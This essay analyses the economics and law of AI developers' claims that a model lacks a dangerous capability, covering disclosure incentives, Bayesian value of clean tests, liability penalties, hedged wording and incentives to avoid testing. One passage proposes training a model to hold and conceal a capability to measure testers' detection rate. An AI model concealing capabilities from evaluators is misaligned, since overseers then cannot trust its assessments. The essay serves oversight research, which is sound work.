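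The developer's own silence is weaker evidence that its model lacks the capability. Bull and Watson cite *State v. Simons*, in which the state accused a man of selling spirits without a licence and the court accepted his failure to produce one as sufficient proof that he had none. That inference was sound because he had every reason to show a licence if he held one. A developer would want to withhold a record of its model designing a weapon, so readers learn little when it produces no such record.

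Lipman and Seppi (*Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, 1995) studied a decision-maker who hears from several informed speakers with a limited ability to prove their claims. They found that surprisingly little provability is needed if the decision-maker knows that the speakers have conflicting preferences about the decision. Roughly, the decision-maker can accept an unrefuted claim if another speaker would be able and willing to refute it were it false.

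In both models, the opponent already knows the truth, but a critic of an AI model has to discover it. An outside evaluator with a week's access to a version that refuses dangerous questions is not an informed opponent. Critics may also keep quiet, because an evaluator may depend on the developer for future access, and a biologist who finds a way to make a pathogen with the model's help might responsibly tell only the developer. The conditions come closest to holding for ordinary hacking skills, since many capable people would enjoy proving a developer wrong and can do so on a practice server. They are furthest from holding for novel biological weapons, because few people could recognise a success and fewer would publish it.

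Someone can also prove a negative by checking everything, if the list is short enough. In *No news is good news*, Marinovic and Varas (2016) point out that one faulty component proves a space shuttle is unsafe, while proving it safe requires examining every component. A model's testers, unlike a shuttle inspector, can't check everything.

Bull and Watson show that if each side could compel the other to produce every existing document, the difference between positive and negative evidence would no longer matter. But if a court demands the record of a dangerous result and the developer produces nothing, the court cannot tell whether the developer is hiding the record or never had one, unless it already knows. An employee with a copy can show that the record exists, which is one reason SB 53's protection for whistleblowers matters to absence claims.

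### The value of a clean result

A clean test result is evidence, though, and how strong it is depends on the test. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. If the capability is there, the developer's test finds it with probability q. If it isn't, the test never raises a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model has the capability after a clean result is

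0.2(1 − q) / (1 − 0.2q).

Finding nothing with a poor test (q = 0.1) lowers the chance that the model has the capability from 20% to only 18.4%, while finding nothing with a good test (q = 0.9) lowers it to 2.4%. A developer that tested nothing can also report that it found nothing, but the chance then stays at 20%.

If readers can't see q, all three reports look alike. If each group contains a third of developers, readers should put the chance that a model has the dangerous capability at 14.3% after any clean report. The careful developer's model then looks about six times as risky as it is, and the untested model looks safer than it is. The careful developer has paid for good tests but gets no more trust than the developer that ran none.

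Even if readers could see q, the developer would need a test that catches about 96% of real capabilities to bring the chance below 1%.

### Could unraveling work on effort?

A developer can prove that it searched for a dangerous capability, even though it cannot prove that the capability is absent. Logs of attempts, records of fine-tuning runs and contracts with expert testers exist only if someone did the work, so they are positive evidence in Bull and Watson's sense. This suggests that unraveling could apply to effort, with thorough testers disclosing their records and outsiders inferring from a developer's silence that it tested less. None of these economists drew this inference about AI testing.

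In the example, the developer with q = 0.9 shows its records, and readers lower their estimate for its model to 2.4%. Their estimate for each of the other two models is then 19.2%. The developer with q = 0.1 can lower the estimate for its model to 18.4% by showing its records too. Readers then know that the silent developer did nothing, and their estimate for its model returns to 20%. They can now tell how much evidence each clean result provides, although nobody has proved that a capability is absent.

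The records would show what the testers did, but readers would still have to estimate q from them. A developer could measure q more directly by training a model to have a capability and conceal it, then counting how often testers who haven't been told about the capability find it. This estimate would probably be too high for real capabilities that nobody has thought of.

A developer could also choose which tests to show. Suppose it runs five independent tests, each with q = 0.5, and publishes one clean result. A capable model would give at least one clean result in five about 97% of the time, so the selected result lowers the chance that the model is capable only from 20% to 19.5%. If the developer had run a single test and reported the outcome either way, a clean result would have lowered that chance to 11.1%. Bull and Watson (2018), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*,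 describe the general problem that hard evidence may mislead if the party showing it has private information that is strong compared with what the evidence seems to show.

Milgrom's buyer can allow for this kind of selection. In one version of the model, the buyer can take in only some of the salesman's data, so the salesman reports the most favourable items and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. This works because the buyer knows how many items there are. A developer would have to convince readers that it had listed every test it ran. The claim that it ran no others is also negative, but it is easier to support, since the list is finite and the people who ran the tests could expose an omission.

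Cost is a fairly weak objection to unraveling on effort, because showing records is much cheaper than doing the tests. A careful developer therefore has good reason to show them, though a careless one might not bother. In the example, the developer with q = 0.1 would lower readers' estimate by less than one percentage point, and even a small expense could outweigh that. Readers would then treat it like a developer that did nothing, which is nearly right. The bigger problem is understanding the records. Grossman mentions a doctor who could explain his work on ulcers to a patient only by giving the patient years of medical training. Most readers of a system card would likewise need experts to interpret a fine-tuning log for them.

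A stronger objection is that companies may have commercial reasons for secrecy. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* explains why managers disclose selectively by analysing information that lowers a firm's value when the firm reveals it. The prompts and tools that get the best performance from a model in a weapons test may also make it a better product, and competitors would like to have them. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for its redactions from METR's assessment. Readers can't infer bad news from a redaction if a company with good news would have made the same one.

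The most convincing tests are also the most hazardous to publish. One such test fine-tunes the model on good solutions to a dangerous task, and publishing those solutions would help attackers. In standard disclosure models only the seller can lose from disclosure, but here the public could lose too, so readers should not want everything published even if the developer offered it.

A developer could avoid both problems by showing the details to an outside evaluator, who reports publicly on how good the tests were. Theory gives no single prediction about how this would affect what the developer itself discloses. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found that, under some conditions, when others disclose more, a party discloses less if disclosure is costly and more if concealment is costly. In *Disclosing to Informed Traders*,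 Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023) present a model in which better public information can lead a firm to volunteer more.

Unraveling on effort is therefore likely to be partial. Developers can disclose the amount of testing, the number of attempts, the kind of testers and whether they fine-tuned the model, while revealing little else. They have stronger reasons to withhold their methods, which also strongly affect q. Anthropic already publishes details of the first kind, as it did for the RNA design test of Mythos 5.1.

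Grossman suggested that sellers who cannot prove quality could instead offer a warranty against something buyers can observe. A carmaker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down. A developer could likewise promise $10 million if anyone demonstrated the capability within a year. If a real capability would always be discovered in that time, the promise would cost the careful developer about $240,000 on average and the one that tested nothing $2 million. The developers would need to know only how well they had tested, not whether their models had the capability. However, Grossman assumes that buyers can't affect the chance of a breakdown, while people who wanted the $10 million could work hard to draw the capability out. The payment would also be trivial compared with the harm from a weapon.

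### When silence is good news

Penalties can change what readers infer from silence. Marinovic and Varas model a firm whose value is either high or low and whose manager always knows which. Proving good news costs money, and announcing bad news is free. Outside news occasionally exposes a low value, and if the manager was hiding it, the firm may face a costly lawsuit. They cite GlaxoSmithKline, which agreed in 2012 to plead guilty and pay $3 billion for withholding information about the heart risks of its diabetes drug Avandia. Employees had told the government about two internal studies that the company had concealed.

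Let μ be the rate at which outside news exposes a low value, and θ the expected cost to the manager when it exposes a value he was hiding. Hiding then costs μθ per unit of time. The benefit is the share price p, which in the model equals the market's belief, from 0 to 1, that the value is high. In the simplest version, a low value never recovers, and the manager becomes willing to announce bad news once p has fallen to μθ. If proving good news is expensive enough, the outcome depends on the size of μθ:

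- If μθ is 1 or more, hiding never pays. The manager announces bad news at once, so silence shows that the firm is sound.
- If μθ is somewhat lower, the market slowly loses confidence in a silent firm until p reaches μθ. Managers with bad news then announce it at random times, just often enough to keep p at that level.
- If μθ is very low, managers never volunteer bad news.

The managers' timing has to be random. If the market expected every manager with bad news to speak on a certain day, silence that day would send the price to its maximum, so they would all prefer to stay silent. Suppose outsiders expose a hidden problem once every two years on average, and the loss from exposure equals the value of 1.2 years at the top share price. Then μθ is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, and in the middle case the market remains at least 60% confident in a silent firm. If the loss equaled two years at the top price,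 silence would prove that the firm had no hidden problem.

For the same reason, firms stop paying to prove good news, since investors already think well of a silent firm. Firms can be better off with a high risk of lawsuits than with none. Marinovic and Varas also consider a whistleblower who investigates in the hope of a reward. Some managers then always hide bad news, however large the penalty. If none did, the whistleblower would have no reason to investigate, and hiding bad news would be safe.

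The model fits a developer that has tested thoroughly, would be punished for hiding an alarming result, and says nothing. SB 53 provides some of that punishment, but its fines are small. If outsiders exposed hidden results once every two years on average, the $1 million maximum for a single violation would mean an expected fine of at most about $500,000 a year for hiding one. A leading developer probably gains far more than that from being trusted, so the fine alone would not make its silence reassuring. Damages on the scale of the $2 billion securities example might, although pure silence does not violate Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements.

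The comparison fails for a developer that does not know whether its model has the capability. Let r be the probability that a developer discloses the capability if its test finds it. If the starting probability is again 20%, the probability that a silent developer's model has the capability is 0.2(1 − qr) / (1 − 0.2qr).

| | Never discloses (r = 0) | Discloses half the time (r = 0.5) | Always discloses (r = 1) |
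|---|---|---|---|
| No test (q = 0) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Poor test (q = 0.1) | 20% | 19.2% | 18.4% |
| Good test (q = 0.9) | 20% | 12.1% | 2.4% |

A penalty for hiding bad news raises r but not q, and a developer that fears having to disclose might even choose to test less. Readers learn nothing from the silence of a developer that ran no test, however harsh the penalty.

The comparison can also fail because of timing. The manager in the disclosure model learns of bad news before anyone else and can announce it first, but an AI developer may be among the last to know if someone invents a tool that draws a new capability out of an old model. Outside news is also less reliable for AI models, since experts can disagree about whether a demonstration shows uplift. In *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News*, Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer (2024) model a manager who faces outside news that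 may be false. They find no equilibrium in which managers follow a fixed rule about when to disclose.

Losing good-news disclosures would also do more damage in AI than in Marinovic and Varas's model. Their manager always knows the truth, so a firm that stops proving good news saves money, and readers can still infer much of the same information from its silence. A developer's silence is informative only if readers have some idea of q, which they would get mainly from the testing records. A developer that benefited from silence would have less reason to publish those records.

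## When does a penalty for being wrong make hedging the best choice?

A developer that publishes a statement about a dangerous capability must decide how firmly to word it. Suppose each wording brings the developer a benefit B, for example because customers trust the model more or regulators ask fewer questions. Each wording also carries a probability p that someone contradicts the statement and a court then holds the developer liable, which costs it L. The developer chooses the wording with the highest B − pL.

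The table uses invented numbers for three wordings from the ladder. Firmer wording is worth more to the developer but is easier to contradict.

| Wording | B | p | B − pL if L = 10 | B − pL if L = 100 | B − pL if L = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat claim | 10 | 0.15 | 8.5 | −5 | −65 |
| Scoped claim | 7 | 0.02 | 6.8 | 5 | −3 |
| Non-committal claim | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The flat claim is best when L is 10, the scoped claim when L is 100 and the non-committal claim when L is 500. The developer switches between two wordings when L equals the difference in their benefits divided by the difference in their probabilities. The switch from the flat claim to the scoped one comes at (10 − 7)/(0.15 − 0.02), or about 23, and the switch from the scoped claim to the non-committal one at (7 − 2)/0.02 = 250.

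With these numbers, a moderate penalty leads to scoped claims, which are probably what the public should want, since they describe what the tests found. But this result depends on readers valuing scoped claims. If readers thought a list of named tests was little better than evasion, so B for the scoped claim fell from 7 to 3, the scoped claim would never be the best choice. The developer would switch directly from the flat claim to the non-committal one at an L of about 53.

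L also includes losses other than legal penalties. A developer whose flat claim is publicly shown to be false may lose customers or provoke new regulation. If those losses already came to 100, the developer would choose the scoped claim without any legal penalty, and adding a fine of 1 would not change its choice. A new penalty changes the wording only if it raises L past a switching point.

### Exposure over a model's life

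A small annual risk can add up to a p of about 0.15. If there is a 5% chance each year that someone contradicts a flat claim, the chance over three years is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Over ten years it is 40%. The risk for a scoped claim need not grow this way, because later discoveries don't change what the tests found. If that risk stays at 2% and the benefits stay the same, the L at which the developer switches from the flat claim to the scoped one falls from 100 for one year of expected exposure to 24 for three years and about 8 for ten.

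A steady 5% annual risk is a simplification. The risk may fall as people lose interest in an old model, or rise as better tools make its hidden capabilities easier to find. Developers that publish their weights have the most reason to hedge because they can't recall them, whereas a developer that keeps its weights private can end outsiders' experiments by retiring the model. Legal deadlines limit the exposure. Investors must bring section 11 claims within three years of the offering and Rule 10b-5 claims within five years of the violation. Over five years, a 5% annual risk adds up to about 23%.

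### Careful and careless developers

Suppose two-thirds of developers test carefully and have a 10% chance of being contradicted if they make a flat claim. The other third test carelessly and have a 25% chance, so the average is still 15%. With a scoped claim, both have a 2% chance, since even a careless developer can accurately describe the few tests it ran. The careful developer switches from the flat claim to the scoped one when the penalty reaches 3/0.08 = 37.5, and the careless one switches at 3/0.23, or about 13.

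If L is between 13 and 37.5, only careful developers make flat claims, so readers can tell the two groups apart by their wording. Above 37.5, both groups hedge, which economists call pooling. Readers then have to treat every developer as a 15% risk, although some are 10% and others 25%. An expert could still tell them apart by judging the tests each scoped claim describes, but most readers could not.

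A good-faith exception can separate the two groups again by lowering p only for careful developers. Suppose courts spare careful developers nine times out of ten and never spare careless ones. The careful developer's risk falls to 1% for a flat claim and 0.2% for a scoped one, so its switching points rise tenfold, to 375 and 2,500.

| Penalty L | Careful developer, no exception | Careful developer, with exception | Careless developer, either way |
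|---|---|---|---|
| Below 13 | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| 13 to 37.5 | Flat | Flat | Scoped |
| 37.5 to 250 | Scoped | Flat | Scoped |
| 250 to 375 | Non-committal | Flat | Non-committal |
| 375 to 2,500 | Non-committal | Scoped | Non-committal |

When L is below 13, the exception has no effect on wording, because even a careless developer finds the flat claim worth the risk. The exception also depends on courts recognising careful testing. If courts also spared careless developers nine times out of ten, both groups would make flat claims up to an L of 130, and readers again couldn't tell careful developers from careless ones.

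Courts might also decide that no amount of testing makes a flat claim reasonable, and apply the exception only to scoped claims. The careful developer would then switch to the scoped claim at a penalty of about 31. From there, careful and careless developers would both make the scoped claim until the penalty reached 250, when the careless developer would switch to the non-committal claim.

The benefits would probably change too, once readers noticed the pattern. If they came to see a flat claim as a sign of careful testing, its value might rise to 12 and the value of a scoped claim might fall to 5. Careless developers would then gain more by copying the flat claim, and the penalty would have to exceed that difference of 7 divided by 0.23, or about 30, to deter them. Careful developers would keep making flat claims up to an L of 87.5 without the exception and 875 with it.

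### Which penalties are large enough?

Actual penalties vary widely. In 2025 the median securities class action settlement was $17.3 million, according to Cornerstone Research's *Record High Median Securities Class Action Settlement Amount Amid Slower Settlement Activity*. The Global Legal Post's *IPO-related filing issues push US securities class action settlements to highest level* gives an average of $40.6 million. Settlements of at least $100 million averaged $200 million, according to the insurance magazine Carrier Management (2026).

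We can use the probabilities in the first table to calculate how much extra benefit would justify the riskier wording at each penalty size.

| Loss if contradicted | Extra benefit that justifies a flat claim over a scoped one | Extra benefit that justifies a scoped claim over a non-committal one |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53 maximum for one violation) | $130,000 | $20,000 |
| $17.3 million (median settlement) | $2.2 million | $350,000 |
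| $40.6 million (average settlement) | $5.3 million | $810,000 |
| $200 million (average of the largest settlements) | $26 million | $4 million |
| $2 billion (the section 11 example) | $260 million | $40 million |

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $127,000 a minute. SB 53's maximum fine for one violation would not deter a flat claim that brought in even two minutes' more revenue than a scoped one. The fine could matter if the flat claim brought in almost no extra revenue, as may be true of claims about biological weapons. A lawsuit by the Attorney General would also bring legal fees, bad publicity and the disclosure of internal records, on top of the fine.

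Securities liability is more likely to change wording, but p varies by law. Rule 10b-5 requires intent or recklessness, so p is close to 0 for both careful and merely careless developers, and the rule does little to separate them. Section 11 carries the largest potential damages and requires no proof of fault, which gives both groups a strong reason to keep flat claims out of a registration statement. It has no good-faith exception for the company, although the law provides one for a fine that, on these figures, is too small to need it.

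Investors are also suing more often. The law firm Cooley (2026) cites 117 new federal securities class actions in the first half of 2026, compared with a half-yearly average of 97. Fifteen of them were about AI, close to the total for all of 2025. AI lawsuits are a broad category, so the rise is only weak evidence that it has become riskier to claim a model lacks a dangerous capability.

If securities liability affects wording, we would expect a company to write more cautiously for investors than in its safety reports. Anthropic's share-offering document fits this prediction. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reported that it devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted about 69,800 words in the section,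 compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

Length is a poor measure of hedging, though, and Anthropic may have more risks to describe. The change in what it claimed is better evidence. Its August denial was about how fast research was moving. In the November 2 filing, the company said it had "not designated" any current model, which is a claim about its own decision and much harder for an outsider to contradict. But two documents written for different purposes can't show that liability caused the change. Mowshowitz also thought the filing downplayed the danger from AI and mentioned existential risk only briefly, so heavy exposure to liability did not make the company candid about everything.

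### Lying costs and legal liability in economic theory

The calculation so far assumes that the developer doesn't know whether its flat claim is true. Economists more often study a sender who does know. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, analysed a sender whose quality t lies between 0 and 1 and who always wants the reader to overestimate that quality. The sender can claim any quality x, but incurs a lying cost equal to k times a function that grows at an increasing rate as x moves away from t. The cost could come from random audits, for example.

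Kartik proved that, however large k is, claims never reveal every sender's quality exactly, provided that better senders make claims at least as high as worse ones and that the best sender's penalty is smallest when it tells the truth. In the equilibria Kartik studied, nearly everyone exaggerates. Readers adjust for this, so a sender who told the truth would seem worse than it is. Lower-quality senders inflate their claims by amounts that readers can work out, while those near the top all make the highest claim because no higher one is available.

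For example, suppose every quality is equally likely, both sides' losses grow with the square of the error, and the sender wants the reader to overestimate quality by 0.1. If the lying cost is k(x − t)² and k = 1, a sender of quality 0.5 claims almost 0.6, and the reader correctly infers 0.5. Senders above about 0.86 all claim 1. Doubling k halves the typical exaggeration to 0.05 and raises the cut-off to about 0.93. As k grows without limit, claims approach the truth.

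In Kartik's analysis, heavier penalties make claims more accurate without necessarily making them vaguer. In an extension, the sender can make a vague statement, such as "my quality is between 0.1 and 0.3", without penalty if it is true. Kartik showed that an equilibrium still exists in which no sender gains from being vague, because readers respond as if the sender had claimed the lowest quality in the range. This result requires a sender who always wants to seem as good as possible.

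Unlike Kartik's sender, an AI developer can be honest and still pay the penalty. The sender can nearly eliminate its lying cost by telling the truth, but a developer that sincerely makes a flat claim still risks L if someone finds a better way to elicit the capability. Readers also shouldn't assume the worst about a vague developer, since a careful one may be vague because it is uncertain. Kartik's result applies better to what a developer knows, such as how many tests it ran and what they found. For claims about those facts, a higher penalty should mainly reduce exaggeration.

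Theory gives mixed predictions about penalties based on investors' losses. Ma (2020), in *Shareholder Litigation and the Information Content of Management Voluntary Disclosure*, studied managers who have to compensate shareholders for buying at an inflated price. These managers disclose only a range that contains what they know. Raising liability sometimes narrows the range, but beyond a certain level it makes disclosures less precise. The 2016 thesis version, which has the same title, adds that good news is more informative than bad news when liability is high and less informative when it is low. Other theoretical work finds that, within a certain range of damages, larger awards lead managers to disclose more.

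A legal duty to disclose can also lead managers to withhold intermediate news. Without a duty to reveal a private forecast, a manager withholds only sufficiently bad news, as in Dye's model. When Rule 10b-5 imposes a duty, theory predicts that the manager discloses good news and sufficiently bad news but withholds news in between. The good news also tends to be more precise, and managers with better information are more likely to disclose. If AI developers behaved the same way, they would be most likely to withhold mildly worrying results, such as a trial that found some uplift but not enough to cross a threshold. However, this theory is about forecasts such as expected earnings, and developers' duties to report test results come mainly from laws other than Rule 10b-5.

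### Does it help to demand refutable claims?

A regulator might accept only claims that evidence could refute. Olszewski and Sandroni (2011), in *Falsifiability*, asked whether this requirement deters experts who know nothing. In their model, a tester gives an expert a reward u for a theory that rules something out. If what the theory ruled out happens, the expert pays a penalty d. An expert who refuses the contract gets nothing.

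In a simple example, someone will draw one ball from an urn with balls of n colours, and an expert has to name a colour and claim it can't be drawn. The expert receives a reward u and pays a penalty d if that colour is drawn. An informed expert, who has seen inside the urn, names the rarest colour. It has at most a 1/n chance of being drawn, so the contract is worth accepting whenever u is at least d/n. But an ignorant expert who names a colour at random is also wrong with probability 1/n, whatever is in the urn, and can accept the same contract. With ten colours, a reward of 1 and a penalty of 8, guessing earns 1 − 8/10 = 0.2 on average.

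Olszewski and Sandroni proved a much stronger result for data that arrive over many periods. They call a theory falsifiable if, after any finite run of data, it rules out some possible continuation. However small the reward and however large the penalty, an ignorant expert can choose at random among falsifiable theories and expect a net gain, whatever the data are. This holds even if the tester never runs out of data and the expert judges every option by its worst case. The expert chooses once, before any data arrive, and the tester can't detect that the choice was random.

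With coin tosses, for example, the expert can pick a random sequence of heads and tails and claim that the first ten tosses cannot produce it. The expert then does the same for the next eleven tosses, the next twelve and so on. Each claim can be refuted, but the chance that any of them ever will be is at most 1/1,024 + 1/2,048 + …, which adds up to 1/512.

A careless AI developer can do something similar without randomising. It could claim that its model can't complete one obscure laboratory protocol in three attempts. Someone could refute that claim, but probably nobody will try. This works only if the developer can choose the claim. If the tester asks whether red in particular is impossible, an ignorant expert can't spread the risk across colours. An ignorant expert who fears the worst case will refuse whenever d is larger than u, while an informed expert will accept if red is rare enough.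 A regulator could limit a developer's choice by fixing the capability, the comparison and the dangerous level, which developers now mostly set themselves.

The design of the penalty also matters. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that contracts that pay an expert when the data support the theory can't screen out ignorant experts, as long as payoffs are bounded and change smoothly with the theory and the data, but that some contracts that charge the expert when the data count against the theory can. In one, the expert receives a small fee but pays a penalty if only white swans appear for a long time and then one of another colour does. The tester sets the required run of white swans so long that the expert's own theory makes the penalty very unlikely, so an informed expert expects to profit. However cleverly an ignorant expert randomises, some run is always long enough to refute most of the theories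 it might have offered. This contract is too artificial to copy into a statute, but it proves that a well-designed penalty can sometimes succeed where a simple demand for refutable claims fails.

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) are more optimistic. They argue that demanding falsifiable theories can expose worthless ones if the informed expert can acquire more information. In the urn example, suppose the reward is 1, the penalty is 20, and an informed expert can pay 0.5 to learn of a colour that won't come up. That expert gains 0.5, while someone guessing among ten colours loses 1 on average. AI developers are closer to this case because a careful developer can run more tests before making a claim, although no test can make it as certain as the urn expert.

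### Reasons not to hedge

Readers may discount vague wording so heavily that it has no value. If the benefit of the non-committal claim fell from 2 to 0, the developer would keep making the scoped claim up to an L of 350 instead of 250. The benefit could be negative if the developer's safety framework requires extra safeguards after a non-committal claim. If those safeguards cost 10, the non-committal claim would be worth 2 − 10 = −8, and the developer would switch to it only above an L of 750.

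Some customers, such as hospitals or banks, may also refuse to give an AI agent access to their networks unless the developer says plainly what the agent can't do. If that raised the benefit of the flat claim from 10 to 20, the highest L at which the developer would still make the claim would rise from 23 to 100. SB 53 creates similar pressure towards scoped claims by requiring large developers to summarise their assessments. These pressures can make claims more informative, but a customer who demands a flat claim may get one that the evidence doesn't support.

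Pressure from different audiences may also help keep a company honest. *Disclosure-Disciplining Mechanisms* presents a theory in which a manager reports good news to raise capital more cheaply and bad news to avoid helping competitors. The manager tells the truth when the two incentives balance, and the threat of shareholder lawsuits makes disclosures more credible only in certain circumstances. An AI developer has a similar conflict, since it wants customers to believe that its model excels at biology and regulators to believe that the model would be little help to a bioweapons team.

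Hedging can also create liability. The calculation set p at 0 for the non-committal claim, which is fair if the developer is unsure. But if a developer writes "we cannot rule out the capability" after its own testers have demonstrated it, a court could find that half-truth misleading. Suppose this developer has a 30% chance of being caught and held liable, and reporting the result is worth 0 to it. Hedging is then worth 2 − 0.3L, so disclosure is the better choice for any penalty L above about 7. A developer with no such result still has a p of 0 and can hedge safely.

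A penalty for knowingly telling half-truths can therefore be much smaller than one that leads careful developers to avoid flat claims, and it falls on the developers that have something to hide. But it applies only to those that know about the capability, so a developer could keep its p at 0 by never running the test that would reveal it.

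## Does liability discourage developers from looking for the capability?

A developer that finds a dangerous capability can no longer honestly deny it and has a record of what it knew and when. *Operational Agency* (2026), an analysis of fault for AI systems, notes that product-liability law has long allowed a company's own safety reports and risk analyses as proof that it knew of a danger or could have foreseen it. A developer that never tests for the capability has no such record. The kind of fault that a law against false statements requires determines how strongly it rewards this ignorance.

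### One test under different rules

Suppose a developer has run its usual tests on a new model, found nothing alarming and wants to say that the model lacks a dangerous capability. There is still a 20% chance that the model has it. Deeper testing would cost 1 and would detect the capability 90% of the time if it is there. If the developer finds it, safeguards will cost another 30. If the developer misses it, there is a 50% chance that someone else will demonstrate it, and the developer will then pay 100 if held liable.

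If the law punishes only statements that the developer knew were false, it gives the developer a reason not to look for the capability. Testing costs 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 30 = 6.4 on average, and skipping the test costs nothing because the developer never learns the truth, so the developer skips it. The law does deter the developer from lying about a finding, since a lie would cost 0.5 × 100 = 50 on average and the safeguards cost only 30.

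Now suppose the law also punishes honest but unreasonable claims, and courts consider it unreasonable for a developer to firmly deny the capability without running the deeper test. Skipping the test then costs 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10, so the developer tests. It also tests under strict liability, but pays an extra 1 on average for capabilities that the deeper test misses.

| What the law punishes | Average cost of testing | Average cost of not testing | Developer's choice |
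|---|---|---|---|
| Only knowing falsehoods | 6.4 | 0 | Stays ignorant |
| Unreasonable claims too | 6.4 | 10 | Tests |
| Every false claim | 7.4 | 10 | Tests |

The reasonableness rule works only within limits. If safeguards cost more than 50, the developer prefers to risk the liability. It also skips the test if courts wrongly accept its shallow tests as reasonable more than 36% of the time. Its third option is to skip the test and write "we cannot rule out the capability". Hedging this way is the cheapest choice if a firm denial would be worth less than 6.4 extra to the developer and the 30 includes the value of the lost denial.

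The size of the penalty also matters, because testing costs the developer less than skipping it only if liability exceeds 64. If each unit is $1 million, SB 53's maximum fine for one violation is 1, and skipping the test costs $100,000 on average, compared with $6.4 million for running it. SB 53's standard of fault favours testing, but its fine is too small to make testing the cheaper choice. Damages under Rule 10b-5 can be far larger, but that rule requires intent or recklessness, so it is closer to the first row of the table.

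### Why a duty to disclose can stop sellers from testing

Economists found a similar problem in laws that require sellers to disclose what they know. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984), a working paper for their 1985 article, studies a seller that can test its product for free. Buyers can't see whether the seller has tested, but they can verify any result it shows them.

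For example, suppose a seller earns 100 if buyers are sure its product is safe, 90 if they think there is a 20% chance it is dangerous, and nothing if they know it is dangerous. With no duty to disclose, buyers can't take silence to mean that the seller hasn't tested. If they did, the seller would test in secret, then show a good result and earn 100, or hide a bad one and still earn 90. Buyers therefore take silence to mean a bad result, and the seller has to test and reveal what it finds, which earns it 80 on average. If the law requires the seller to disclose any result it has, buyers can believe that a silent seller hasn't tested. The seller then skips the test and earns 90, and buyers learn nothing more about whether the product is safe.

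*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) gives the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish them. It attributes the result to the cost of testing, but *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) points out that testing is free in Matthews and Postlewaite's model. Making AI tests cheaper would therefore not by itself remove the incentive to stay ignorant.

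Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, added testing costs that differ between firms. Each firm knows what it would cost to learn its product's risk, and tests if the information is worth more. A duty to disclose makes the information less valuable to the firm, which can't keep quiet about a bad result, so fewer firms test. Because consumers also learn more from each test that is done, either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Polinsky and Shavell get the same result when firms are liable for harm caused by negligence. Under strict liability for harm, the disclosure rule makes no difference, because consumers expect full compensation and don't need to know the risk. That last result is of little use for catastrophic AI risks, because many victims of an engineered pathogen would never have been customers and no developer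 could compensate them all.

Less testing is not always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguished information that lets someone raise an asset's value from information that only reveals its value. In Shavell's model, the seller starts out knowing no more than the buyer and, as Weksler (2018) explains in *The Market for Information Intermediaries and Its Effects*, gets nothing from keeping the asset. A seller allowed to hide bad results tests too much, because it profits from good results and can hide the rest. A duty to disclose removes this excess and gives sellers the right incentive to test. However, Shavell found that buyers who acquire information may need the freedom to keep silent, or they won't look for things that are worth knowing.

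Information about a dangerous capability has social value because the developer can use it to add safeguards. But the developer may start out knowing more than its readers, since it knows what the training data contained and how earlier models performed. Bar-Gill and Porat show that a duty to disclose no longer gives the right incentives when sellers have such private hints. Their example is a homeowner who suspects there is water under her house. If she hires a surveyor, she must reveal the report, so she doesn't hire one, and buyers can't tell her from owners who had no suspicions.

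The same thing happens in the testing example if the developer privately puts the chance of the capability at 50% instead of 20%. Testing then costs 14.5 on average, because a finding is more likely. So under a law that punishes only knowing falsehoods, the developers who most suspect the capability have the strongest incentive not to test for it. A reasonableness rule reverses that incentive, because skipping the test then costs 25.

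### Stopping early and testing in secret

A developer can stop testing partway, so it rarely chooses between full testing and none. *A Theory of Influence* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2005), a working paper that became a 2007 article, models a leader who can gather evidence for free, with everyone seeing each piece as it arrives. When the leader stops, someone with different interests makes a decision based on the evidence so far. The decision-maker can't infer anything from the choice to stop, because the leader knows nothing the decision-maker doesn't, but the leader still gains from controlling when to stop.

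Suppose a regulator will allow a model to be released without extra safeguards if she puts the chance that it has the capability at 10% or less. The starting estimate is again 20%, and the developer runs many small public tests, each of which moves the estimate slightly. It stops when the estimate falls to 10% or the tests establish that the model is dangerous. If P is the chance that the estimate reaches 10% first, then 0.2 = 0.1P + (1 − P), because honest evidence can't change the estimate on average. P is therefore about 89%. With complete testing, only the 80% of models that are harmless would pass. By stopping at 10%, the developer also gets almost half of the dangerous models through without hiding or faking any results.

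Brocas and Carrillo found that this advantage shrinks if the decision-maker can investigate for herself. The developer then has to keep testing until further investigation would not be worth the cost to the decision-maker. If she can investigate for free, the advantage disappears. According to a USC news release on the 2007 article, competing sources of information also weaken the effect. Outside evaluators with enough access to AI models could both investigate for decision-makers and provide competing information.

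But a developer may do more research when readers can't see how many tests it runs. Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, studied a biased researcher who can choose which results to show such readers. Suppose readers expect ten tests and the developer shows six that didn't find the capability. They will suspect that the other four went badly, so the developer has to run all ten and show every result. It does more research than it would if readers could watch, and it is worse off. If it had a duty to disclose every result, readers would believe that there were only six, and it could stop there. Henry concludes that such a duty can reduce welfare when the extra research is valuable to society, but becomes more attractive when researchers do withhold evidence.

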